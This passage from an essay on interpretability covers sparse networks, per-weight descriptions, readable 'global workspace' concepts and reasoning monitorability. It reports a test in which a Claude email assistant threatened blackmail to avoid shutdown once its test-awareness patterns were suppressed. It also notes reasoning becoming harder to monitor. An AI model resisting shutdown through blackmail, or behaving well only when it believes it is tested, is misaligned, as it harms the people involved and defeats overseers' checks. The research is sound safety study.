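For a fixed total number of weights, making a network sparser shrank its circuits but made its predictions worse. Widening a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. The researchers have not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has.

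The larger drawback is the extra computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of comparable ability, both to train and to run. That is far more than the "somewhat larger computer" that Wyeth thought a separate module for goals might require.

Memory accounts for little of this disadvantage. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, and its value commonly takes 16. A sparse network therefore needs less than twice as much memory as a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights.

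Much of the capability loss comes from the chips. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in units designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. The faster units generally can't process scattered weights efficiently. A chip designed for sparse networks would reduce the loss, but Gao and colleagues argue that some would remain, because wiring that can connect any weight to any arithmetic unit takes up space on the chip. They also attribute part of the loss to their training method, which leaves many neurons unused.

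So the capability lost to this kind of legibility depends on the machine. On a fixed H100, a sparse network incurs the full penalty. The result is weaker evidence about legible programs in general, because sparsity is only one way to make a network readable, and a legible program need not be a neural network.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A small circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters in any text. They removed the weight, found where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places in a short piece of code. One weight, for example, mattered mostly near words for speaking, such as "called"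 and "shouted".

They then removed the weight everywhere except in the places that fit the description, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

L₀ is the loss of the intact network, L_∅ is the loss with the weight removed, and L_f is the loss when the weight is kept only where the description applies. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and keeping it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the description recovers 80% of the increase. To pass, a description had to recover at least 75% of the increase, and keeping the weight only where the description did not apply had to recover at most 25%. The description also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

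They tested samples of nonzero weights from four networks, including a sparse and a dense one that Drori had trained on simple stories:

| Network | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

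Sparse training made individual weights much easier to describe, especially the ones that mattered most. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse networks passed the strict test. But 85% of the sampled weights failed it even in the most readable network. Some of them may need a longer description or make sense only together with other weights. A description that passes also explains a weight only partly, because it covers when the weight matters but not what it contributes.

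### How far people can read large models

The language models that people use every day are dense and much larger. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces parts of such a model with a substitute built from more readable features and draws a graph of which features led to a particular output. Gao and colleagues report that it has produced explanations of many kinds of behaviour in commercial models. But it does not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular positions, and the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. The graphs may also partly reflect the substitute rather than the model itself.

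Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read a narrower part of a model's activity. They looked for patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some later point, even if it never does. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

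h_{ℓ,t} is the model's activity in layer ℓ at position t in a text, and h_{final,t′} is its activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_{ℓ,t} would alter h_{final,t′}, and 𝔼 is the average over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a middle layer's activity by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that people can read.

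When the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in this list, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing these patterns changes the model's answers, so they are part of the calculation and not just a record of it. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, and replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changes the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

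Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that these patterns represent only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and was about as good as before at finding facts in a passage. But its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller model.

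Nobody trained the models to have this readable layer of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a common format is useful because the model can store an intermediate result once and use it in many calculations. If so, the pressure to reuse information may make part of a capable program more legible, as the argument from limited memory suggests. However, the method searches for patterns linked to words, so it would miss an equally useful format unrelated to words.

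The method leaves much of the rest unread. It works best for concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists concepts without showing how they relate. Its output is mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and in later layers it sometimes produces words the researchers can't interpret. They also warn that well-practised behaviour may bypass these patterns, so monitoring them is not enough to rule out harmful plans.

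### Is mechanistic interpretability doomed?

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave lower priority to its work on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many candidate features. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work had failed to provide insight into the behaviour of AI systems because the field rested on a flawed assumption.

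Gao and colleagues accept that their method can't fully explain the most capable models. They propose building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in larger ones. They also suggest explaining a large model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception. As a first step, they trained sparse networks to match the internal calculations of a dense one. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and translated the change into the dense network, the dense network's prediction changed as expected. Both networks were small, with four layers, and a second test produced a weaker effect.

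Wyeth may be right that mechanistic interpretability is doomed if the goal is complete reverse engineering. Nobody has fully explained even the small sparse networks, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". But slow progress so far does not prove that they do.

"Doomed" is too strong a verdict on partial explanations. In one test, a Claude model acting as an email assistant learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model did not threaten blackmail, but before it had written anything, its readable patterns included "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed the patterns linked to being in a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. The researchers learned something useful about why the model had behaved well, without understanding most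 of the model. Anthropic says that one of the outside commentaries it invited, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reports an independent replication of some of the findings on another model.

### Reasoning that models write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that people can read without special tools. Limiting the length of this text also limits computation, because the model does a bounded amount of computation for each token. Training under such a limit could therefore provide a small test of Wyeth's idea that scarce resources make the best methods unreadable.

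Limiting the length of a model's reasoning could make it easier or harder to follow. Removing repetition and false starts makes reasoning clearer. Once only useful steps remain, further cuts would favour abbreviations and codes that help the model but mean nothing to a reader. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with different limits and comparing how well people can use each copy's reasoning to predict its answers or find its mistakes. The copies compared would have to be equally accurate, since a weaker model might write clearly and still be wrong.

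In September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability in its GPT-6 Astra model, meaning that misbehaviour is harder for people or software to detect by checking the model's reasoning. Two commercial models can differ for many reasons, so only a controlled experiment could show what a length limit does.

A limit might also leave the text readable but incomplete. When researchers asked a Claude model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared among its readable internal patterns, but the text it wrote contained no arithmetic. If shorter reasoning led models to leave more steps out of the text, people would need tools like Gurnee and colleagues' to recover them.

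### How far these measurements are from the optimum

The capability lost to legibility is the gap between the best possible program for a machine and the best legible one. Trained networks need not be either program, so comparing a dense network with a sparse one doesn't measure this loss. Suppose a dense network scores 80 on some measure, a sparse one scores 70 on the same machine, and the best possible program would score 95. The best legible program might score 94, a loss of 1 point, or 75, a loss of 20. The measured difference of 10 points is compatible with either loss.

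The planning game avoids this problem because its optimum is exact, but that optimum is the best strategy, not the best program for a particular machine. The calculation penalizes each click but not the memory or time needed to choose it. A plain table with one byte for each of the game's 16 million states of knowledge would not fit into the 8-megabyte chess computer's program memory. A larger machine could store the table or recalculate the strategy as needed, but on a small enough machine, a one-line rule might be the best program.
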